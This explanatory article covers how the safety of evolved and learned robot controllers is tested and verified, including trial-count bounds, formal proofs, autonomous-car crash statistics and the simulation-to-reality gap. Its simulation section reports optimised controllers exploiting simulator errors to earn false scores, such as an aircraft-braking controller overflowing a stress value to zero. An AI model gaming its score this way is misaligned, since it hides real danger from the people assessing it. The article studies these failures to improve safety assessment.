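# Assuring the safety of evolved and learned robot controllers: testing and formal verification

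## Evolved and learned controllers, and what it means to call one safe

A robot's controller is the function that turns its sensor readings into motor commands, usually many times a second. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote this function by hand. For tasks such as walking on rough ground or steering through a cluttered room, researchers now often use an evolutionary search or a machine-learning algorithm, which tries out versions of the controller, scores them and keeps those that score well. Much of the literature calls the result a policy. Because nobody wrote it line by line, its makers cannot show that it is safe by explaining what each line is for. Instead, they can run it many times, in simulation or on hardware, and count the failures, or they can prove mathematically that, in a model of the robot and its surroundings, it cannot break a stated rule.

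### Where the controllers come from

Evolution works on a population of candidate controllers, each encoded by a genome, which is a list of numbers or symbols. For a neural network, the genome is typically the list of connection weights. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016) describes how the software lets every candidate attempt the task and gives it one number for overall performance, the fitness. High scorers survive and supply mutated or recombined copies for the next generation, while low scorers drop out. After enough generations, the best candidate goes onto the robot. Besides neural networks, *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007) lists state machines and sets of stimulus-response rules as possible controllers, and describes how a system called SAMUEL evolved such rules for tracking, navigation and obstacle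 avoidance.

Most of this happens in simulation because evolving controllers on hardware is slow and risky. Silva and colleagues cite a small wheeled robot from the 1990s whose controllers took up to ten days of continuous evolution. Controllers from the first generations can behave badly enough to damage the robot or hurt a bystander.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single controller instead of evolving many. The robot receives a reward after each step, and the algorithm adjusts the controller's parameters to increase the expected total reward. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained networks this way to drive a Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot, to a target through an arena it had no map of. Their reward per step was 3 times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001, with a final +1 for arriving or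 −1 for hitting an obstacle.

Imitation needs no score for the task. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, an expert is recorded doing the job and a network is trained to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list overfitting among its hazards and note that learned controllers in general do poorly outside the conditions of their training. On a robot, the two problems make each other worse. A small copying error takes the robot into a situation the expert never encountered, so the recordings hold no example of it and the next error is likely to be larger.

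### Why a high score is not a safety claim

All of these procedures normally optimise an average. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, write the goal of evolution strategies (methods that perturb a controller's parameters at random and move towards the perturbations that score better) as finding the parameters θ that maximise

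E_ξ [ r(π_θ, ξ) ]

where π_θ is the controller with those parameters, ξ stands for whatever varies by chance from run to run, and r is the total reward of one run. Reinforcement learning maximises an expectation of the same kind, usually with later rewards discounted. Behaviour cloning minimises the average copying error over the recorded situations. Nobody can compute these expectations exactly, so in practice the software averages over the situations it happened to try.

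A controller can have a high average reward despite rare disasters, because common successes outweigh them. Under the Turtlebot reward, a controller that crashes in one run out of a thousand, where it would otherwise have arrived, gets −1 instead of +1 in that run, which lowers its average reward by 0.002 per run. Taking two extra steps in every run lowers the average by the same amount. The crash also forfeits any progress reward still to come, so its actual effect is somewhat larger. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training meets its requirements "only in expectation".

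In the same paper, Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task, picked the five best and gave each 100 random trials. None of them collided with anything. A verifier, a program that reasons about all permitted inputs instead of sampling some, then found inputs that make each of the five drive into a wall. Collisions were not limited to inputs that never occur in use, since further measurements put the five controllers' collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. At those rates, 100 trials without a collision is unsurprising.

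Amir and colleagues had already found something similar on a larger scale. They kept 780 networks that had succeeded in at least 96 per cent of training runs. For 752 of these, the verifier found sensor readings at which the robot drives forward into an obstacle even though it has a free direction to turn to. The suspicion about unrealistic inputs is stronger here, because the check covers a single step from any reading within set bounds, regardless of how the robot would have got there. But the team did reproduce unwanted behaviour of this sort on the physical robot.

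Failures can be far rarer than that and still matter. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of a thousand episodes would show no falls about 99 times in 100.

Making the reward and the safety rule coincide does not help much either. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, an episode fails when the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the score already penalises exactly the events that a safety rule would forbid. Yet in *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) could not verify any of their controllers with near-maximal scores as safe for 200 steps, and could verify one for only 27. Their method encloses the robot's possible states in boxes that are a little too large, so a failed verification may be a false alarm,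 but the score still did not predict how many steps could be verified.

### Why reading the controller seldom helps

Inspecting a neural network controller the way a programmer reviews code also reveals little about whether it is safe. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, attribute the difficulty to the fact that the logic came from training rather than from a programmer. The Turtlebot networks are tiny by current standards, but their nine inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and three outputs require 483 weights and biases, hardly any of which means anything by itself. Each of the 32 hidden units is either on or off for a given input, which allows up to 2³² (about four billion) on-off patterns, each with its own linear formula for the output.

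Recurrent networks, which are often trained by evolution, are even harder to analyze because they carry information over from earlier steps, so the same sensor reading can produce different commands at different times. Evolved programs and rule sets can also be hard to understand, although they look more readable, because mutation and recombination don't favor tidiness. The winning controller may contain some rules that never fire and others that matter only in combination.

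Some researchers choose more readable representations for this reason. König and colleagues use decision trees, in which each branch compares one variable with a threshold. This helps, but someone can read the whole controller and still miss that it may cause a collision.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall and drives towards it, commanding a speed of

v = max(0, d − 0.5).

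The rule is a single line and looks prudent: slow down on approach, stop half a metre short. Whether it is safe depends on what the commands do to the robot. Control engineers call the robot's body and surroundings, as described by a model of how they move, the plant. Here the plant is

next d = d − 0.1v + w

with steps of a tenth of a second, and with w a disturbance between −0.01 and 0.01, so up to a centimetre per step in either direction. The robot starts with d between 1.0 and 1.2, and d must stay above 0.

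The controller and plant together form a closed loop, in which each command changes what the robot senses next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) represents this loop as the map g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller and f(x, u) is the plant's next state given state x and command u. Safety is a property of g, so studying π alone may not reveal whether the robot is safe, as the wall example shows.

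Let the floor slope gently towards the wall, so that w sticks at −0.01, and start the robot at 1.0. While d is above 0.5, each step shrinks the excess over 0.5 by a tenth and then takes off another centimetre, which gives

d after n steps = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ.

At step 17 the robot is just over 0.5 metres from the wall. At step 18 it is at 0.490 metres, and the commanded speed is zero. The slope keeps pulling it down a centimetre per step, and the controller cannot compensate because max(0, …) rules out reversing. At step 67 less than a tenth of a millimetre remains, and at step 68 the robot hits the wall. Starting from 1.2 metres only delays the collision to step 70.

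Now let w vary at random instead, with each value drawn independently and evenly from −0.01 to 0.01. To hit the wall within 100 steps the disturbances would have to add up to about half a metre in one direction, while the standard deviation of their sum over 100 steps is under six centimetres. The chance is below one in a trillion. Anyone who tests the robot this way will see run after run in which it glides up to the half-metre mark and hovers there. (Much longer runs would tell a different story: below 0.5 nothing ever pushes the robot back, so it drifts, and on average it finds the wall after roughly 8,000 steps.)

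### Saying what "safe" requires

A specification is the precise statement of what the robot must always or never do. For the wall robot the rule in words is "the robot never touches the wall". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things unfold over time, it reads

□ (d > 0)

where the box means "at every step from now on". The companion symbol ◇ means "at some step from now on", and either can carry a time limit, so that □ with the interval [0, 100] covers only the first 100 steps.

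The two symbols match two kinds of requirement. A safety property requires that a bad event never happens, and a progress property, which computer scientists usually call liveness, requires that a good event eventually happens. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, stress that one recorded run can refute a safety property, whereas no finite run can refute a progress property that has no deadline, because the robot might still arrive. Refuting that kind of property takes an argument. Amir and colleagues supplied one for some Turtlebot controllers, which at certain readings turn left, then right, then left again. The controllers are deterministic and the readings repeat exactly, so the robot will turn on the spot forever. When the checks covered such loops as well as collisions, 778 of the 780 networks failed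 at least one check. If the requirement sets a deadline ("reach the target within 200 steps"), a finite run can refute it.

A robot can meet a progress property and break a safety property in the same run. The wall robot comes within 0.7 metres of the wall by step 18, from any permitted start and under any permitted disturbance, so ◇ (d < 0.7) always holds. On the sloping floor, a test that checked only for arrival would record a success about 60 steps before the robot crashes.

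Robot benchmarks have this problem. *SafeManip* (2026), a test suite for robot arms, scored safety separately from task success. On one set of household tasks, 29 to 42 per cent of runs broke at least one safety property, depending on the controller, and some of those runs counted as successes. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot runs, treats the share of runs that pass the success test while breaking a safety property as the test's false positive rate. In a real-robot trial in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a controller reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs both with and without a safety override, but it collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without the override and in none with it. The trial had only 18 runs with the override, so the exact figures mean little, but the success rate clearly did not reflect the difference in collisions.

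### Three claims that share a word

People call a controller "safe" based on three quite different findings. Corso and colleagues use the word when adequate exploration has found no failure, and also when the estimated probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it in much the same way for ships. The third finding is a mathematical proof about the controller.

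"No failure was found" describes only the runs already done. It would be true of the wall robot after a thousand random 100-step runs, but how much evidence of safety it gives depends on how many runs there were and how hard the testers tried to make the robot fail. Uesato and colleagues warn that ordinary random runs can give a "false sense of safety", even if the test is as long as the training was.

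The claim "the probability of failure is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, over a stated distribution" is stronger, because it covers runs that nobody has made yet. The acceptable failure rate is ε, and δ is the risk that an unlucky sample has misled the tester. The distribution must specify where the robot starts, how the disturbances arise and how long a run lasts. For the wall robot with random w and 100 steps, the claim holds for any ε of practical interest, but it does not carry over to another distribution. In a building where one floor in ten slopes as above, the robot will hit the wall in one run in ten, even though the original figure is still correct for level floors.

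The claim that no failure is possible from a stated set of states in a stated model involves no probabilities. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists what such a claim must specify for a network-controlled system: the initial states, the equations of motion, the admissible perturbations, the controller, the length and number of time steps, and the goal and unsafe sets. Changing any of these may change whether the claim is true. For the wall robot, the claim is false over 100 steps, because the run from 1.0 with w stuck at −0.01 hits the wall at step 68. It is true over 60 steps, because a closer start or a stronger push towards the wall never leaves the robot further away, so no collision can happen before step 68. This result holds only for disturbances of up to a centimetre. On a slope twice as steep, the robot reaches the wall at step 37, but this does not contradict the proof because that slope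 is outside the original model.

A proof of this sort implies a failure probability of zero for every distribution that stays inside the model. However, a very low failure probability does not imply that the robot is safe under every disturbance the model permits. The wall robot's failure probability is below one in a trillion under random disturbances, yet a permitted disturbance can make it crash.

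The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse because both use the word "verified". Curcio and colleagues use it for a probabilistic claim about the operating region of their controllers, while König and colleagues use it for a proof. Curcio and colleagues report safe regions about 6 times (for a cart and pole) and 224 times (for a quadrotor drone) as large as mathematically certified ones, but failures in the larger regions are only probably rare, whereas failures in the certified regions cannot happen if the modelling assumptions hold.

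## What a number of successful trials proves

Suppose a robot gets through n trials without a failure, and its makers want to claim that it fails in at most a fraction ε of runs. Write p for its true failure probability, which nobody knows. If p is the same in every trial and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a controller with p above ε, this chance is smaller than (1 − ε)ⁿ. A tester who makes n large enough to bring (1 − ε)ⁿ down to δ will therefore pass an unacceptable controller with probability at most δ. Solving for n gives the zero-failure bound:

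n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

Twenty trials without a failure show, at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), only that the failure rate is at most 14 per cent. A robot that fails in one run out of seven has almost a one-in-twenty chance of completing twenty runs without a failure. Supporting a failure rate of at most 1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence takes 459 such trials, and 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995. At 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials n needed to support a small maximum failure rate ε is close to 3/ε, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

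By this bound, the 18 collision-free runs with a safety override are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15 per cent. The 100 collision-free trials that Corsi and colleagues ran for each of their five best controllers support only an upper limit of 3 per cent, well above the collision rates they measured later. The simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, and it would take about 330,000 episodes without a fall to show that its rate is no higher than that.

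The 95 per cent describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular robot meets the target, which also depends on how likely that was before the test. The test also rejects many controllers that meet the target. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 0.1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, and one with half that failure rate has a 22 per cent chance. Even a controller with a tenth of that failure rate fails the test about one time in four.

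### One failure, and when to stop

If a failure does occur, the tester has to add up the chances of seeing that many failures or fewer. With k failures in n trials, the claim "at most ε" needs

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. One failure in twenty trials raises the 95 per cent bound from 14 to 22 per cent. For a target of 0.1 per cent, a test plan that tolerates one failure needs 4,742 trials instead of 2,995.

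Starting with the shorter plan and switching to the longer one after a failure gives a bad controller two chances to pass. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing the first 2,995 trials without failure, and another 2.6 per cent chance of failing once in them and then completing the remaining 1,747 without failure. The risk of wrongly passing it is therefore 7.6 per cent, although the reported risk would be 5 per cent, and every further extension increases the risk.

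Statistical model checking does this kind of calculation with a stopping rule that accounts for looking at the data along the way. Software generates random runs, checks each against the specification and stops once it has enough evidence for a verdict at the stated confidence. The specification usually has a time limit, so every run gives a definite yes or no. The simplest version uses the zero-failure bound as its stopping rule, accepting after n runs without a failure and rejecting at the first failure.

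The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more forgiving rule in the 1940s. Suppose a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is acceptable and 1 per cent is not. After each run, the software divides the probability of the results so far if the rate is 0.1 per cent by their probability if it is 1 per cent. A clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure divides it by 10. The software accepts the controller when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20. A controller with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, even though the software checks after every run.

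With no failures, this test ends after 332 runs, 33 more than the 299 required by the zero-failure bound for 1 per cent. Unlike that bound, it lets a controller pass after a single failure, but the failure adds about 254 clean runs to the number required. A second failure within the first 177 clean runs leads to rejection. Controllers with failure rates between 0.1 and 1 per cent may be accepted or rejected.

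### One failure in a billion missions

Running enough trials in a simulator is easy when the target failure rate is 1 per cent, but some machines have far stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft electronics fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

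Also in 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion per 10-hour mission. The mean time to failure is then about 10 billion hours. Testers can run several identical units side by side, which divides the waiting time for a first failure:

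| Units on test | Expected hours until one failure | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000,000 | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 114,155 |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 114 |

These are average times to a single failure, and one failure gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the target is met would take three times as long, even with no failures.

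Butler and Finelli did find a kind of system that can be tested in a practical amount of time. If a program makes one decision a day and testers can check each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. But a flight controller takes in ten or more inputs a second, as do many robot controllers, so testers have no idle time to skip. A cluster running fast simulations in parallel, at a million robot-hours every hour, would get through 10 billion hours in a little over a year, though any error in the simulator would carry over into the result.

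The failure rate drops as programmers test a program and fix the bug behind each failure, so the trend might be used to estimate the rate after the last fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities, on which every fix cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 fixes. But a bug has to cause a failure before anyone can fix it, and according to the same line, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the six programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, assuming that a line through six points holds across eleven further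 powers of ten.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why the waits grow like this. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the ones that remain are rare, and removing them improves reliability less and less. In the command-and-control system they analyze, raising the mean time to failure from 289 to 1,054 units, less than a fourfold improvement, took nearly twelve times as much cumulative testing. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. This is a bigger worry for a learned controller than for ordinary code, because the usual fix is more training, which can change every weight in the network.

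### Counting miles

Cars have the largest test record of any autonomous machine, so they show how the bound works out in practice. A car's crash rate is easy to measure when it crashes often, but gets harder to measure as the car gets safer. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated the crash rate of the planning module in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, from only about 6,000 simulated episodes. The rate was 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate.

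*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the think tank RAND, treated each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Updating the benchmark would not change the result much. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US fatal crash rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would require 214 to 272 million miles.

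The 275 million figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20 per cent would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. For injuries, which are some seventy times as frequent as deaths, a few million miles without one would be enough. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when they concluded that nobody could establish the fatality rate by test-driving before putting the cars on sale.

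Ten years later, one fleet has almost reached that number. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The percentages imply about 183 such crashes, compared with about 1,024 predicted by the human benchmark. The benchmark is adjusted upward for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment the reduction would be about 74 per cent, still far too large to be due to chance.

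Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths because, it says, its mileage is too small for a statistically significant comparison. It does report 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death, 55 fewer than the benchmark predicts, which implies that about three occurred. So at most about three of the classified crashes were fatal. If none were, the zero-failure bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the 2013 human rate. With three fatal crashes, the bound would be 2.9. (The units do not match exactly, since the national figure counts people killed, on all kinds of road.) Waymo is right that the data cannot yet show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, although its record on serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely.

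The fleet record also came only after the cars were on the road, as Kalra and Paddock feared. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) lists Waymo's earlier comparisons, at 7.1 million and then 56.7 million miles. The reduction in crashes with a reported injury was already 80 per cent at 7.1 million miles and has barely changed since. But all these miles were driven on public streets with no one at the wheel, so someone had to decide that the cars were safe enough before this record existed. Waymo says that it bases its release decisions on a separate safety case, and describes the crash statistics as validation after the fact.

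### Starting from what is already known

Before any road test, engineers may have simulated a car for billions of miles or verified a simple backup system that stops it. The zero-failure bound doesn't use this knowledge. A Bayesian calculation can include it in the prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses what the assessor believes before the test. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the arbitrary details of the prior can determine the result.

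Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, get around this with a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor commits to little more than a confidence a that the failure rate is no worse than some engineering goal g. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever of them gives the least support to the claim. For a clean record and a claim of "at most ε", the worst prior places all the belief a exactly at g and all the doubt, 1 − a, just above ε, where a bad car is most likely to get through the test by luck. After n clean miles, the confidence that p is at most ε is then at least

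a(1 − g)ⁿ / [ a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − ε)ⁿ ]

This works much like the ratio in Wald's test. The odds that the car is good start at a to 1 − a, and each clean mile multiplies them by (1 − g)/(1 − ε). Zhao and colleagues set ε at the human fatality rate and g a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident of the goal starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, so the odds have to slightly more than double. That takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. For an assessor who is only 10 per cent confident, the odds have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

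The 69 million miles is about a quarter of RAND's figure only because the assessor was already 90 per cent sure that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver. The reduction is justified if that confidence comes from a thoroughly verified backup system but not if it comes from optimism, and the formula gives no way to tell which. Littlewood and Strigini had already made the same criticism of Bayesian arguments in general. To conclude after a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an assessor essentially has to believe it beforehand. The method does have one safeguard against wishful claims, which is that no amount of failure-free driving will support a failure rate below g, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates.

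Robots with modest targets need a manageable amount of testing. Zhao and colleagues mention vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of at most one in 1,000. With 90 per cent prior confidence, the formula requires 830 miles without failure, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure bound.

A failure adds more to the required testing under this method than under a standard one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a car with one death on its record and a claim of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. Supporting that claim takes 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even with the strong prior belief. The worst case includes the possibility that a good car would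 be very unlikely to fail, so an observed failure is strong evidence that the car is not good.

Even this caution can fail if the records are too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, but some logs don't record which type of error occurred. This missing detail has no effect on the conservative calculation until the first error, when its effect becomes very large. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before the error. An assessor who knew the type of error needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor with the coarse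 log.

After an error, an assessor who knows only the total number of errors regains confidence faster than one who knows the type of each. A good monitor might almost never make one of the two types of error, so an error of that type is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor with only a total count cannot take this into account. If the assessor's prior knowledge doesn't set a separate lower limit for each error type, one error of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of successes restores it. For logs that record only the total, Salako and Muhammad offer a safe method, which is to repeat the calculation for every possible split of the errors between the two types and keep the lowest result.

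### When clean trials count for less

Except for the extra allowance for error types, every calculation so far assumes that the trials are independent, come from one fixed distribution, and use one fixed controller. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the calculations then usually make the robot look safer than it is.

Suppose the robot that drives towards a wall crashes on sloping floors, and one building in ten has a sloping floor. A tester picks a building at random and does 1,000 runs there. Nine times out of ten the floor is level and every run succeeds, so the tester reports a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate across all buildings is 10 per cent. Because all the runs used the same floor, they count as only one trial of whether slopes cause crashes. One run in each of 29 randomly chosen buildings would be better evidence, since 29 successes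 would support a failure rate of at most 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Counting time steps as trials makes little sense for the same reason, because what a robot senses now is nearly the same as what it sensed a tenth of a second ago.

Salako and Muhammad examined what happens to the conservative calculation when the assessor is not quite sure that the trials are independent. Confidence rises at first as the clean record grows, then peaks and declines, eventually towards zero. A very long clean record is consistent with a safe monitor, but also with a long stretch of easy conditions, and past a certain length more clean trials do not help distinguish the two. The more certain the assessor is of independence, the later the decline starts.

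The distribution of situations can also change between the test and actual use. Suppose that 2,995 clean trials support a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent, but one situation in a hundred in actual use is of a kind that never came up in the test. The robot might fail in all of those, so the trials support only a limit of 1.1 per cent for actual use. More trials from the old distribution can reduce only the 0.1 per cent, because they still leave out the new situations.

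A crash rate pooled across several cities can be wrong for one of them, as Waymo's was for Austin in 2024. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. Both may be correct, because the studies count different crashes and the institute's data end in 2024.

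Freeways are a plainer case, because the 271.3 million-mile comparison covers only surface streets. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California, and a day later another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state barred the cars from its freeways, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt of the year. The state's restrictions stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The company says that in the construction-zone incidents the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. Those incidents would therefore not have appeared in the injury statistics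 even if the statistics had included freeways, but a specification should surely forbid driving into a work zone full of people.

Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole, but it gives weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Zhao and colleagues worked out in 2020 how much testing carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles that it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor has replaced a strong belief that the car meets the safety goal with a weaker belief that the new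 version is no worse than the old one. The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

Even if nobody changes an evolved controller after testing, the trials used to select it cannot also serve as evidence of its safety. Suppose 250 candidates each fail in 3 per cent of runs. If each does 100 trials, about 12 will have a perfect record by luck alone, and evolution selects for such records. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that whichever candidate has a perfect record fails in at most 3 per cent of runs, the tester would have to give all 250 candidates 280 trials each, 70,000 in total. The tester could support the same claim with far fewer trials by choosing the winner first and then giving it 99 new trials, all of which it must pass.

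## Testing in simulation and the gap to the real robot

Testers can run a hundred trials on a physical robot within days, but seldom the thousands that a stricter target requires. A simulator can run those overnight. Evolving or learning the controller takes far more trials than testing it. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) describes evolving a neural network that steers a small wheeled robot through a maze. The trials added up to 45 million simulated seconds, which would have taken over 17 months of continuous running on the robot but took about four hours on a workstation of the time.

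The reality gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the physical robot. Some gap is unavoidable because every simulator omits some details and gets others slightly wrong. For evolved and learned controllers, the gap tends to be larger than the simulator's general accuracy would suggest.

### How search magnifies a simulator's errors

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) point out in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that engineers usually know what their simulator models badly and avoid relying on it, whereas an optimisation algorithm does not. A candidate's simulated score is its real score plus the simulator's error for that candidate, so selecting the highest simulated score favours large overestimates as well as good controllers. Suppose 1,000 candidate gaits would all carry a robot 400 millimetres, and the simulator's errors are independent and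 normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 millimetres. The top-scoring gait has an expected error of about 320 millimetres, so it appears to carry the robot almost twice as far as it really would. An evolutionary algorithm then breeds from this gait, and the offspring inherit the behaviour that triggers the error.

The robot driving towards a wall could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the simulated wall is 10 centimetres thick and the software checks for contact only every tenth of a second. At 2 metres per second the robot covers 20 centimetres between checks, so it can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next. The hand-written rule never commands more than 0.7 metres per second, so no test of that rule would reveal the bug. A search that rewarded distance covered would probably find it quickly.

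*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects real cases in which evolution exploited errors in a simulator. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that used simple numerical integration, whose errors built up during fast motion. Some of the creatures twitched small body parts very rapidly, and the errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Nick Cheney's team evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between steps. The software pushed these cells back out, which added energy and made the robots vibrate across the floor.

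A third case most closely resembles a safety test. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring candidates by the mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Almost at once, the simulator gave near-perfect scores to some of the most dangerous candidates possible. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's memory and became zero, which the simulator recorded as no stress.

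Some other stories in the collection involve a badly chosen score rather than a simulator error. Sims rewarded walking speed and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A real robot with that shape would fall too, so a hardware trial would have confirmed the score.

Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often such things happen. Mouret and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality for one robot, a four-legged machine with eight motors whose gait depends on only two numbers. They evolved gaits in simulation ten times and tested the best one from each run on the robot. In ten seconds, these gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 in reality. The standard deviation was 55 millimetres in simulation and 425 in reality, so gaits that performed almost equally well in simulation differed widely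 on the robot.

With only two parameters, the team could then map the whole search space, using 5,500 runs on the real robot (about 15 hours of walking) and as many in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. Gaits in one region scored well in simulation but very badly in reality, mostly because the simulator handled slipping feet and unstable postures poorly. In another region, gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality, and the two sets of movements looked alike.

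### Randomising what the simulator gets wrong

Jakobi's remedy was to stop the search from exploiting the simulator's errors. The designer picks the few interactions between robot and surroundings that the task depends on, and models those roughly. Everything else the simulator needs in order to run takes random values that change from trial to trial, over ranges so wide that a controller relying on any of them will do badly in some trials. The modelled interactions also vary slightly, by about as much as the designer thinks the model may be wrong. Each candidate's fitness is its average score over several trials, which favours candidates that work in all of them.

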